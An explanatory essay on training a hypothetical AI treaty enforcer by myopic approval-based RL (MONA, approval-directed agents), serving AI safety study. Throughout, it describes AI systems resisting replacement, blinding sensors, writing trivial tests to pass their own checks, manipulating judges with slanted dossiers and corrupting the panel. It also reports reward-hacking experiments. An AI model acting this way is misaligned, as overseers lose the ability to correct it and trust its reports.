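# Training an AI to keep a lasting order by human approval of each step

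## The job of keeping order and the case for short-sighted training

Order maintenance means keeping a set of rules, or a balance of power between states, in force for decades or longer with no end date. Governments, courts and inspectorates do this work now. Some writers on the long-run future think an AI system could take over part of it, for instance by policing a permanent ban on a weapon. AI safety researchers worry that such a system, if it learns to aim at results far in the future, may also learn to gather power or deceive its overseers. One answer is to train the system only on the score of its present action, which human judges set according to the consequences they foresee.

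### A job with no end date

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution built on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep pursuing its goals for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. One goal they list for such an institution is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the same research organisation, writes of "indefinitely-binding AGI-enforced treaties" between countries. Two countries would give an AGI the goal of enforcing their treaty, and each would need a way to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs obey it too. MacAskill thinks both countries would often want such a treaty because it would spare them the losses of a conflict,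 though he allows that it need not last forever.

*Freeing Thucydides*, a forum post that its author labels speculative, uses a standard argument from the study of war to explain why rivals would hand the job of keeping order to an AI. A country that disarms has only its neighbours' word that they will not take advantage. Inside a state, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes whoever breaks them, but no world body has ever had both the force to do this to great powers and their trust. An AI that controls weapons and keeps to a fixed set of rules might have both. The post also argues that the parties would prefer a permanent settlement, since a temporary deal leaves the balance of power open to a later challenge.

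Weapons bans without an end date already exist. The Chemical Weapons Convention is "of unlimited duration", according to *Article XVI Duration and Withdrawal* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A state may still leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Members must declare and destroy their stocks, and a later article covers measures to ensure compliance, including sanctions, according to the guide that begins with *Article I* from the OPCW, the body that carries out the convention.

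Now suppose that a group of states bans a class of weapons permanently and gives an AI system, the treaty enforcer, the job of upholding the ban. Its mandate is to keep the weapons out of the world for as long as the treaty stands. Its working week is much more ordinary. It places sensors around a factory, orders an inspection of a warehouse, or proposes a sanction against a state that has turned inspectors away. Each action goes to a panel of judges, people with whatever aids they have, who give it a score. (The technical literature usually says "overseer" for a judge.)

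The work of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, gives some idea of the volume. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, or about sixty a week, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its findings also show how much can remain uncertain even about the present. In 137 states, the agency had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives it extra information and access. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether the states had any more. The treaty enforcer's judges would face similar uncertainty about the present and would also have to look decades ahead.

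### Reward, return and horizon

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and the training process adjusts it toward those that earn more reward. A reward is a number attached to one step. For the treaty enforcer, take a step to be a week's action and the reward to be the panel's score. The return is the sum of the rewards from the present step onward, and it usually gives later rewards less weight:

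$$G_i = r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary RL trains an agent to maximize the expected return, so the agent can learn to take an action because of the later rewards it makes possible.

In a game, the sum of rewards ends with the game, but keeping order has no last step, so the designer has to choose a discount or a cut-off. Small differences in that choice matter a great deal. With weekly steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one year away is worth 59% of a reward today, and a reward ten years away about 0.5%. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward ten years away is worth 59%, and one thirty years away 21%.

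The optimization horizon is the number of steps of reward that count when training reinforces an action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines the short-sighted extreme as a horizon of one step. This is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to zero, which leaves only the first term of the sum. Such training is called myopic training.

### Why distant rewards are thought dangerous

The treaty enforcer could cause trouble even if nobody gave it a sinister goal. The argument, called instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final aim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the standard cases. An agent that no longer exists cannot advance its goal, so staying in operation helps. A change to its goal would usually leave the original goal worse served, so resisting change helps too. Resources and information let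 it do more, and Tarsney suggests that most of these aims can be grouped under power. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) applies the argument to RL, noting that staying switched on is useful under a wide range of reward functions because most goals are out of reach after a shutdown.

If the states replace the treaty enforcer in year five, it collects no reward from year six on. If it is trained over a long horizon, it therefore has an incentive in year four to make replacement less likely, for example by becoming the only system that can read its own sensor network. This holds whether the reward tracks real compliance with the ban or a poor proxy for it.

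Measurement is the other weak point. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described how an agent playing a board game might tamper with the sensor that counts the score, and warned that the problem could get worse for agents that act over longer timescales. It also noted that an agent has an incentive to coerce a human who is part of its reward process. Farquhar and colleagues built a small version of the sensor problem. An agent on a grid with two boxes earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game once it sees a box go in. Agents trained to maximize reward over enough steps learn to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The treaty enforcer would itself place the sensors that supply much of the evidence about its performance.

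*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that a capable agent aiming to maximize its reward would see that it could get more by controlling the reward itself than by doing honest work. It would also see that people might switch it off if they found out, so it would hide its intentions and build up power until it could act without being stopped. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, whether or not they were trained with RL. They add that tests are unlikely to expose this incentive in a sufficiently capable agent.

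Philosophers have questioned how far this argument goes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three increasingly strong claims that the argument tends to conflate: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own aims, but caring about other people and the rule of law keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank to get it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly finds that the argument about agents resisting shutdown needs substantial extra assumptions to support its alarming conclusion.

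Thorstad also thinks that modern systems understand human values too well to make crude mistakes about them. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This is weak evidence about the treaty enforcer, because a sensible answer in conversation does little to show how a system would behave after long training on distant rewards.

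Tarsney takes a position in between. He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it often does little to predict what an agent will do, because one frequently cannot tell which of the agent's options carries more power without knowing its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power. A system strong enough to stop great powers from rearming would already be close to that position, so the worry that an AI will seek power is most credible for this job. Even a designer who fully accepts Thorstad's criticisms would want some assurance that the enforcer has scruples against seizing power.

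A short horizon gives a different kind of assurance, because it does not depend on the system's scruples. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers a system that cares only about reward within its current episode (a bounded stretch of activity in training). If a takeover would take six months to produce any reward and the episode is shorter than that, the system has no incentive to take part. Carlsmith warns that this assurance weakens as episodes get longer, and that the limit has to be real. If the panel could revise the enforcer's old scores in year ten, the enforcer might acquire a stake in what the panel does that year, which would lengthen its horizon without anyone deciding to do so.

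### Two kinds of reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues divide it into two kinds, and much of the case for short-sighted training depends on this distinction.

In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high score by itself. For example, the treaty enforcer proposes a sanction and attaches a dossier that leaves out the accused state's innocent explanation. The judges find the dossier convincing and score the proposal highly.

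Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired plan with a high return that depends on at least two steps, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Suppose honest work turns up a few minor breaches every week, and the judges, who go largely by the compliance record, give each such week a 7. The enforcer could instead move the sensors away from a troublesome factory in the first week and cancel the inspections there in the second. Both moves look slightly wasteful, so the judges give each a 6. After that, nobody is watching the factory, the record shows no breaches, and every week gets a 10. Neither move would have worked alone, because either the inspectors or the sensors would still have detected the breaches.

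| Weeks of reward that count | Honest work | Blinding the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 | 21 | 22 |
| 52 | 364 | 512 |

The figures are invented and leave out discounting. Training favours honest work at a horizon of one week, but it already favours the plan at three weeks, and does so by a wide margin over a year. The short horizon blocks the plan if the judges find its first move even a little worse than the alternative, whether or not they have uncovered the plan.

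In *MONA*, a blog post accompanying the paper of the same name, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that each step of a multi-step hack could also be the one that looks best to people. If the enforcer had presented the sensor move as a sensible saving and received an 8 for it, training on single steps would have encouraged it.

Short-sighted training does nothing to prevent single-step hacking. The blog post defends this trade-off on two grounds. A single action is easier to judge, because the system has fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and less chance to steer events into situations no person has seen before. A single action is also usually less dangerous, because the designer can choose steps small enough to limit the damage each can do. In the treaty enforcer's case, the second ground applies better to installing a sensor than to imposing a sanction, which could start a war within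 a week.

### A long job for a short-sighted system

The job lasts for decades, but the training rewards only the present step, an apparent contradiction. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith wrote that agents with short-term objectives seem more likely than those with long-term objectives to give up power once they are done with it. But he also wrote that people will want AI to serve their own long-term objectives, and that training on tasks with many sequential steps tends to produce long-term objectives by default.

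An enforcer that was literally short-sighted would be bad at its job. If it were scored only on this week's calm, it would never propose a sanction that angers a government now but deters five others over the next decade. It also wouldn't spend money on sensors around a site that might matter in eight years.

The proposed solution is to have the score reflect the judge's foresight. A judge who expects the sanction to deter can give it a high score when the enforcer proposes it, and training on that score alone will still favour the sanction. A score based on how good an action seems, rather than on what it later causes, is called approval. The idea goes back to AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, and MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, turns it into a training method. The system can then take actions that serve the distant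 future without being trained on rewards that arrive later.

But the judges still have to predict whether a sanction will work, for a treaty meant to outlive them, and the enforcer learns from their prediction whether or not it is right. In ordinary RL, later rewards would eventually show whether the sanction worked, at least as far as the reward measures it. One commenter on the blog post asked whether training on the judges' approval would simply produce actions that look good to them but accomplish little. A judge who approves a wrong click when an AI is booking a restaurant table can notice and correct it a moment later, but a judge who approves the wrong sanction may never find out. It is an open question whether anyone can tell, in the week of the decision, which sanctions will help hold a ban together thirty years later.

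## Deciding what the judges score: actions rather than outcomes

A panel could score either the state of the world the treaty enforcer brings about or the next action it proposes. Paul Christiano argued for scoring the action in a 2014 essay, which is preserved on a reference site as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*.

### Arthur and Hugh

The essay has two characters, a human called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

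$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(a)]$$

Here $R(a)$ is Hugh's considered rating of action $a$, from 0 to 1, and the average runs over everything Arthur thinks Hugh might say.

Hugh does not have to be present, because Arthur predicts how he would answer a hypothetical question. In Christiano's sample wording, Hugh understands the situation and has a few hours to choose a score. The enforcer might predict how the panel would score searching a warehouse if its members had spent an afternoon studying the file.

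Christiano acknowledges that such an agent is not optimal. In chess, it plays the moves that Hugh, its overseer, thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano says the agent is limited by its own abilities or the overseer's, whichever are weaker. The enforcer therefore has no reason to withhold a sanction that it can tell will backfire in six years if the panel would still like it after long thought. It also won't suggest a clever use of old shipping records that would delight the panel if it can't predict that reaction.

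The main advantage over Hugh making the decisions himself is that he rarely has to do anything. One Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can think for longer than the real one could, with computers, assistants and even hindsight. He can also rate very small decisions. A chess program's judge might rate only which lines of play to explore next, and the final move would follow from those choices. Christiano argues that if every one of billions of small choices gets careful thought, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

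Hindsight is the least usable aid for a treaty enforcer, because it would take thirty years to get. Predicting what Hugh would say with hindsight therefore means forecasting what will happen over those thirty years.

Christiano also expects the agent and its judge to improve together. Scoring outcomes requires a judge who could, at least in principle, evaluate the entire future. If the judge scores actions instead, a designer can start with a simple agent and an ordinary judge and gradually strengthen both, with the agent helping to improve its judge. This requires the early judges to recognise better judges and approve of moving to them.

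### "Keep the order stable"

If the states instead gave the enforcer the goal of keeping the order stable, somebody would have to define "stable". If it meant that no breaches appear on the record, the enforcer could meet the goal by blinding the sensors. If it meant that no member leaves, the enforcer would have a reason to obstruct a state that lawfully gave notice. An approval-directed enforcer doesn't need a definition of stability, because it predicts how the panel would judge each response available today. When a state gives notice, most panels would prefer logging the notice and continuing inspections to jamming the state's communications.

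The same applies to shutting the system down. In a later Arbital essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considers an agent that has strong instructions to shut down but believes it could serve its users better by continuing. If the users would rate shutting down more highly, it shuts down. The users, rather than the agent, would decide whether an extreme case justified an exception.

Christiano claims that approval-direction fails gracefully after a mistake. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem. But if Hugh, who judges Arthur's actions, is apathetic and evaluates them only superficially, Arthur becomes slack rather than pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values. Christiano expects people to notice this quickly, unless Hugh approves of actions that conceal it.

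That last step is less reliable for maintaining order than for most jobs, because few recorded breaches can mean either that the ban is working or that the enforcer is lax. A panel that skims its inspection reports might not learn which for years, until someone discovered a hidden stockpile. The enforcer would not resist correction, which is valuable, but someone would still have to notice that it needed correcting.

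An approval-directed agent also commits its designers to very little, so they have less to get permanently wrong. A goal-directed system may lock in a bad goal or, as Christiano adds, something subtler, such as a bad theory of decision-making or bad starting assumptions about the world. In a situation nobody foresaw, an approval-directed agent does what its judges would approve of at the time, and with their approval it can change its own design or even its judge. This may be awkward for the treaty's parties, who wanted something that would bind them. If the enforcer is approval-directed, the ban's permanence has to come from the panel and whatever rules bind the panel.

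When judges approve acts one at a time, nobody may be tracking their combined effect. For example, a laboratory asks to keep a small amount of a banned substance for testing protective masks, and the panel reasonably gives the exemption an 8. After forty such exemptions, the laboratories together hold enough for a weapon, though no judge approved of that. A system aiming at the outcome would have tracked the total. Judges can do this too, but only if the file includes the running total and they think to check it.

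*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a set of questions and answers that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, responds to the objection that many subtle mistakes could add up to a catastrophe by saying that people make such mistakes too. It also lists preventing nuclear wars among the things that the assistants he has in mind are not meant to guarantee, though they would help people who are trying to prevent one, for instance by helping to broker a treaty. So an enforcer built this way should not be expected to guard the ban much better than its panel would with plenty of time and help.

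### The bridge

How should Hugh set his numbers? The obvious rule is to give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Christiano shows what goes wrong with it. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If it will hold, crossing is the best action; if not, waiting is. The expected ratings are therefore

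$$\text{cross: } 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99 \qquad \text{wait: } 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$$

and Arthur crosses. The rule rewards it for being probably right and ignores how bad it would be to be wrong.

Hugh could make the ratings reflect how bad a collapse would be compared with waiting. If he gives a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and waiting 0.999, because waiting takes only a little time, then Arthur waits, since crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99. With crossing rated this way, Arthur waits whenever the rating for waiting exceeds the chance of a safe crossing. Hugh could also judge the decision by what Arthur knew when making it, and rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both. The problem disappears if Arthur can predict exactly what Hugh will say, but then Arthur is just following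 Hugh's instructions.

The treaty enforcer will meet many such bridges. Suppose it could force its way into a military depot tonight or negotiate access over two weeks. It puts the chance that the guards have orders to fire, and so to start a war, at 1 in 500. Some of the judges hear from their own governments' intelligence services, so the enforcer assumes that the panel would know. The choice it makes depends on the scale the panel uses:

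| How the panel scores | Expected score, forced entry | Score, negotiation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for whichever is best, 0 for the other | 0.998 | 0.002 (expected) | Force entry |
| Whole numbers: clean entry 10, delay 9, war 0 | 9.98 | 9 | Force entry |
| Fine scale: clean entry 1, delay 0.9999, war 0 | 0.998 | 0.9999 | Negotiate |

These figures are invented, but the second row describes the kind of form people actually fill in. On a ten-point scale, the smallest penalty a judge can give delay is one point, which implies that the judge would accept a 10% risk of war to avoid it. Giving delay a 10 as well would make the enforcer avoid any risk, however small.

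A small risk also accumulates in a job with no end. If the enforcer takes one such gamble a week, and the gambles are independent, it has a 90% chance of getting through the first year without a war. That chance falls to 35% over ten years and about 4% over thirty.

The panel would not learn of the danger from experience in time, either. A year of weekly raids would have a nine in ten chance of passing peacefully, and judges going by the record could easily conclude that raids are safe. This makes Christiano's second remedy attractive here, because it would give the enforcer a reason to find out about the guards' orders before proposing the raid. But it works only if the judges can tell what the enforcer knew and have some idea themselves whether the risk is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000.

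### Judging a plan by today's standards

So far the panel has been honest but fallible. An enforcer that wants high scores might also try to change the people who give them. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) compares three kinds of agent on this point. The first is the ordinary RL agent, which has an incentive to tamper with whatever supplies its reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. Wireheading means getting the reward signal directly instead of doing the work it was meant to reward.

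Observation-utility agents evaluate plans with their current utility function (the rule that ranks outcomes), so a plan to rewrite that function to give higher numbers scores poorly. But if the function measures how much people like the plan, an agent can still manipulate the people, which is the hard problem. Approval-directed agents, the third kind, make human judgment of individual actions part of the process that chooses what to do.

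Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, developed this comparison in 2026. If a human judges the plan "brainwash the human" by their present standards, it scores badly, because a person who has not been brainwashed objects to it. Similarly, if the enforcer could slant the training of next year's judges so that they rate everything it does a 10, those judges would score that plan highly. But today's panel would score it very badly, so the enforcer drops it.

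Byrnes thinks that people sometimes work this way. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and takes pride in being honest himself. He could trick Hugh into admiring him, and once the trick worked, he would have Hugh's approval. But while Alex is still making the plan, he imagines how Hugh would react to it and is appalled. Byrnes adds in a footnote that Alex might trick Hugh anyway. The analogy shows at most that a capable mind can have this kind of restraint. It doesn't show how to build one that does, and Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this leads to a safe system.

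Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a simpler version of the idea in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They start from a procedure in which the agent describes an action, a person scores the description, and the agent then acts. An action that corrupts the scoring comes too late to improve its own score. Having a person score every action before the agent takes it is impractical, so they separate acting from scoring in another way. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks for a score on the other, and training uses only that score.

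Suppose an inspection deserves a 7 and pressing a certain button deserves a 2, but the button adds 10 to whatever score comes next. Ordinary training compares 12 with 7 and favours the button. If the agent draws the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, a press inflates the score of whichever action it asked about. Inspections then benefit as often as button presses do and keep their lead of 5 on average. In a simulated 3D environment, Uesato and colleagues found that standard algorithms learned to tamper, while theirs avoided it and still did the task well. Their proof covers only tampering that shifts all scores equally. It also assumes a user who knows the environment well enough to judge actions by their long-term results, and the experiments used an artificial approval signal with that property. The method protects good judgment from tampering, but the treaty's judges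 would still need to judge well.

Judges who score actions can still be manipulated in some ways. Christiano concedes that if a system is motivated by its scores, it will have an incentive to propose actions whose descriptions alone distort the reader's judgment. The slanted dossier is a mild example. He reports that some safety researchers consider this problem reason enough to reject the approach.

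Arthur could also choose to corrupt the panel if it learns what approval means from examples that people may enter later. Suppose the enforcer can either do nothing or send a message that corrupts the panel. An honest panel would rate doing nothing 0.9 and the message 0, while a corrupted panel would rate doing nothing 0 and the message 1. An agent that counts the message's effect on its own score compares 0.9 with 1 and sends it. In a discussion of his essay, Christiano explained that Arthur would instead start with a probability $p$ that the panel will be corrupted and apply it to both options. Arthur's expected rating is then $0.9(1-p)$ for doing nothing and $p$ for the message, so it sends the message only if $p$ is above about 0.47.

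But $p$ depends on what Arthur expects itself to do, so its belief that it will corrupt the panel can be self-fulfilling. To protect against this, Christiano suggests asking how the judge would rate the action if it had not happened, and keeping each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. When the stakes are high, he would not use the version that learns from examples, and the stakes of a permanent weapons ban are surely high.

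### When a model stands in for the panel

Byrnes sees two difficulties with putting the judge inside the agent's decisions, and Demski had named similar ones. The first is that the human judge can't score the plans directly. Byrnes points out that a person going about the day considers several plans a second, and that useful AI labour on a large scale might involve billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be in the AI's internal terms, which people may be unable to read. So a learned model of the judge has to do the scoring, and it may diverge from the person it imitates.

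A panel could score sixty field actions a week by the treaty enforcer, but it could not score anything that comes before a proposal, such as which sites the enforcer considered and which facts it left out of the file.

Christiano first answers that the AI's model of the panel need not be very good. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, he argues that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they would disapprove of being killed. The right behaviour is surrounded by a wide "crater" of behaviours that are good enough, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating them, and the system can improve from anywhere in it. This argument is persuasive about gross errors but helps less with choosing which of two respectable sanctions will sustain a ban, where a slightly wrong model of the panel could pick the wrong one every time without shocking anyone.

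He also gives more practical answers. A judge who thinks for a few hours at a desk under normal conditions is easier to predict than one who reflects for a thousand years. In high-stakes settings, Hugh should sometimes require Arthur to ask him even when Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur also asks when it only thinks it knows. The FAQ adds random audits, in which the system must explain its reasons in as much detail as the auditor wants and suffers a severe penalty if they are subversive. If a misleading explanation gains 0.1 points and the panel audits one proposal in fifty, the penalty must exceed 4.9 points to deter it, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The FAQ says that nothing guarantees that the explanations match the system's actual thinking, and it calls producing understandable ones a major open problem.

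Another worry is that Arthur might end up pursuing goals internally in order to predict Hugh well. Christiano proposes to make the internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it. This has to stop at the lowest level, where the program just runs its next instruction. He says the most important question to follow up is probably whether one can build such an agent without it developing goals internally.

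### What the panel does not know

The second difficulty is competence. Byrnes says that an agent inventing some exotic technology will consider plans that the judge cannot understand, and that a faithful model of the judge won't understand them either. The enforcer might find a faint pattern in chemical orders that points to rearmament eight years from now, but it won't act on the pattern if the panel would dismiss the evidence.

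Christiano's main reply is that judging an action requires much less than judging a future. If an AI is choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, the judge only has to know which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence and time to think. By this standard, the panel's estimate of whether a sanction will work only has to be at least as good as the one the enforcer can make from the same evidence.

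Scoring actions is much easier for judges than scoring outcomes, and it is the best answer to the complaint that no judge can see thirty years ahead, since the enforcer can't either. But the panel must have all the information the enforcer has. Arbital's *Informed oversight* warns that supervision can fail even when the judge is smarter than the agent. Scores give the right incentive if they estimate an action's true value as well as the agent could, and a smarter judge may fall short of this by missing one fact. Christiano's example was a system asked for original art. If it copies a picture the judge has never seen, the judge's greater intelligence is little help. An enforcer that knows why a factory bought its chemicals, and doesn't tell the panel, puts the panel in the same position.

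Christiano writes in *Act based agents* that the user only has to be within striking distance of the AI, so it would be fine for a person to take days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds. The user may also rely on other people and other AI systems. Byrnes likes the idea of approval-directed agents but has never believed in the training methods that Christiano later designed to produce them, and he doubts that those methods could yield systems powerful enough to matter.

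Christiano calls it a drawback that these agents "only have as much foresight as the user", but thinks this is partly why they are robust. He intended human involvement as a solution only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it is now, and sees little point in planning further ahead. A weapons ban with no end date would have to outlast that period, so its parties would eventually have to replace the human panel while the ban was still in force.

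## Training the system one step at a time

Christiano's essay describes how an approval-directed agent should choose its actions, but a designer also needs a way to train one. One such method is MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented at a machine learning conference in 2025. Christiano's Arthur predicts a rating every time it acts, but a system trained with MONA doesn't have to. Judges score its actions during training, and the training makes it more likely to take the kinds of action they score highly.

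A round of training would begin with the treaty enforcer reading the week's file and proposing an action, such as installing sensors around a chemical plant. Before anyone knows how the sensors will perform, the panel scores the proposal by how useful it expects them to be over the life of the treaty. The training algorithm then makes similar proposals more or less likely in similar situations, based only on that score. The sensors are then installed, and the panel scores a new proposal the following week. A high score that week reinforces only that week's action.

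The change to the software is small. In their experiments with language models, Farquhar and colleagues ran the system through a whole task, split the record into one-step episodes, and passed these to a standard training algorithm.

### What each method maximizes

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation, and training consists of changing the policy. Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$, $a_i = \pi(s_i)$ the action the policy picks there, and $r(s_i, a_i)$ the reward for it. Ordinary RL looks for the policy that maximizes the expected return, which in this notation is

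$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here $j$ counts the later steps up to the last one, $T$, while $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the ways events might unfold. The first term is the reward for the present action, and the sum covers everything that follows from it. All the foresight in ordinary RL comes from that sum. Myopic training drops it and maximizes only

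$$r(s_i, a_i)$$

MONA puts the foresight back by changing the reward:

$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

The instantaneous reward, $r^I$, is what the action earns immediately, such as credit for finishing an installation on budget. The approval, $r^A$, is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Neither term measures what happens at later steps. A designer can also use one score that covers both, as the researchers did with language models.

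In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues call these two sources of foresight "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". Optimization can find a strategy that works for reasons nobody understands. If all the foresight comes through the reward, training encourages a long-term strategy only when the judge can see some merit in it. The system may still surprise people by working at a speed and scale they can't match, or by coming up with a new strategy and explaining why it would work.

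How well such a system can perform depends on the approval. Suppose the approval for each action equals the total reward an expert would go on to collect by taking over immediately afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA system then earns at least as much reward as the expert, because at every step it picks the best action for the expert to continue from, and the expert's own choice is always one of the options. If the expert is the best possible, the system is too. So a panel that could accurately foresee how a good human inspectorate would carry on might train an enforcer that does better than the inspectorate. But "better" here means earning more reward, which is a problem if the reward is flawed.

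### What the system has an incentive to control

The safety argument for MONA concerns what an agent has a reason to influence. The researchers make this argument precise with a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The action $a_i$ has an arrow to a state $s_i$, which here means the situation that the action immediately brings about. That state has an arrow to the next one, $s_{i+1}$, and so on to the last, $s_T$. Each state also has an arrow to its own reward.

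Roughly, an agent has a control incentive on something if it could get more reward by setting that thing directly. In the diagram, the agent has this incentive if the arrows lead from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its objective.

Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper applies this test to both kinds of training. In ordinary RL, every later reward counts toward the present action, and arrows run from that action through each later state to each later reward. The agent therefore has a control incentive on all the states $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and all the rewards $r_i, \dots, r_T$. In MONA, only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ count toward action $a_i$. The agent has a control incentive on these two and on $s_i$, but none on $s_{i+1}, \dots, s_T$ or $r_{i+1}, \dots, r_T$. The arrows to later states remain, because what the enforcer does this week still affects next year, but they don't lead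 to any reward that counts toward this week's action.

Under MONA, the enforcer therefore gains nothing in year four by making itself hard to replace in year five, unless the panel likes the particular move that does this. But the enforcer still has an incentive to control the approval $r_i^A$, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this includes manipulating a human rater, so it would still benefit from the slanted dossier.

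The theorem applies only if the diagram matches the actual training. If judges wait to see how an action turned out before they score it, the diagram needs an extra arrow from a later state to the present approval, and the incentive to control that later state returns. So judges have to score an action by how good it seems before they see how it turned out. The theorem also covers only what the training rewards, and a trained system might still have goals that its designers did not intend.

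### Sensors with blind spots

Suppose the enforcer must choose between two sensor networks for the chemical plant. One is accurate and covers the whole site. The other is cheaper but has blind spots. The panel scores the choice of network now and the compliance record later. The accurate network will detect violations, which will lower the later score to 0.6. The cheaper one will miss them, so the record will look clean and score 1.0.

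| Network | Score now | Score later | Total in ordinary RL | Total in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sensors | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Sensors with blind spots | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The figures are invented and leave out discounting. Given the same four scores from the panel, ordinary RL picks the blind spots (1.6 against 1.3) and MONA picks the honest sensors (0.7 against 0.6).

With MONA, the panel only has to score the honest sensors higher than the network with blind spots. Ordinary RL would pick the honest sensors only if the panel scored the blind spots below 0.3 at the outset, and the panel wouldn't score them that low unless it already suspected something serious. If the clean record went on for fifty weekly scores, each 0.4 higher than the honest record's, the advantage would grow to 20 points, which no opening score between 0 and 1 could offset.

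But the panel does have to rank the options correctly. Say the honest network's 0.7 is made up of an immediate reward of 0.3 and an approval of 0.4. The cheaper network gets an immediate reward of 0.4 for saving money and an approval of only 0.2, for a total of 0.6. Then a judge misreads the site plan and overlooks the blind spots, and the panel sets the cheaper network's approval at 0.35. Its score is now 0.75, so under MONA the system also picks the network with blind spots. Nothing that happens later corrects the mistake. If the panel went back to check, it would find a clean record and probably conclude that it had judged well.

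Even a panel with excellent foresight could make the same choice as ordinary RL if it forecast the wrong thing. Suppose it predicted the later scores exactly and used those predictions as its approval. The honest network would get 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and the network with blind spots 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, so the panel would favor the network with blind spots. The panel needs to predict whether the ban will hold, and the compliance record is only a rough guide to that.

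### Code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings built to make multi-step reward hacking easy to see. In the main comparisons, both methods got the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks.

In the coding task, the model first writes ten tests for a programming problem, each with an input and the correct output. It then writes a program and earns a reward for the share of those tests that the program passes. A separate language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The task stands in for work in which people depend on an AI to help measure its own performance, as the treaty's parties would if the enforcer placed its own sensors.

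After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The program passed all ten tests, but the model did badly on a set of thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model wrote more varied tests and a program that really sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but it did better on the held-back tests. The researchers ran each method ten times and confirmed that the MONA model had tried the trick during training and had not adopted it.

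The researchers told the model, Gemini, that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because it already solved such problems well and they wanted to leave it room to improve. They believe this instruction subtly affected what the model explored and learned.

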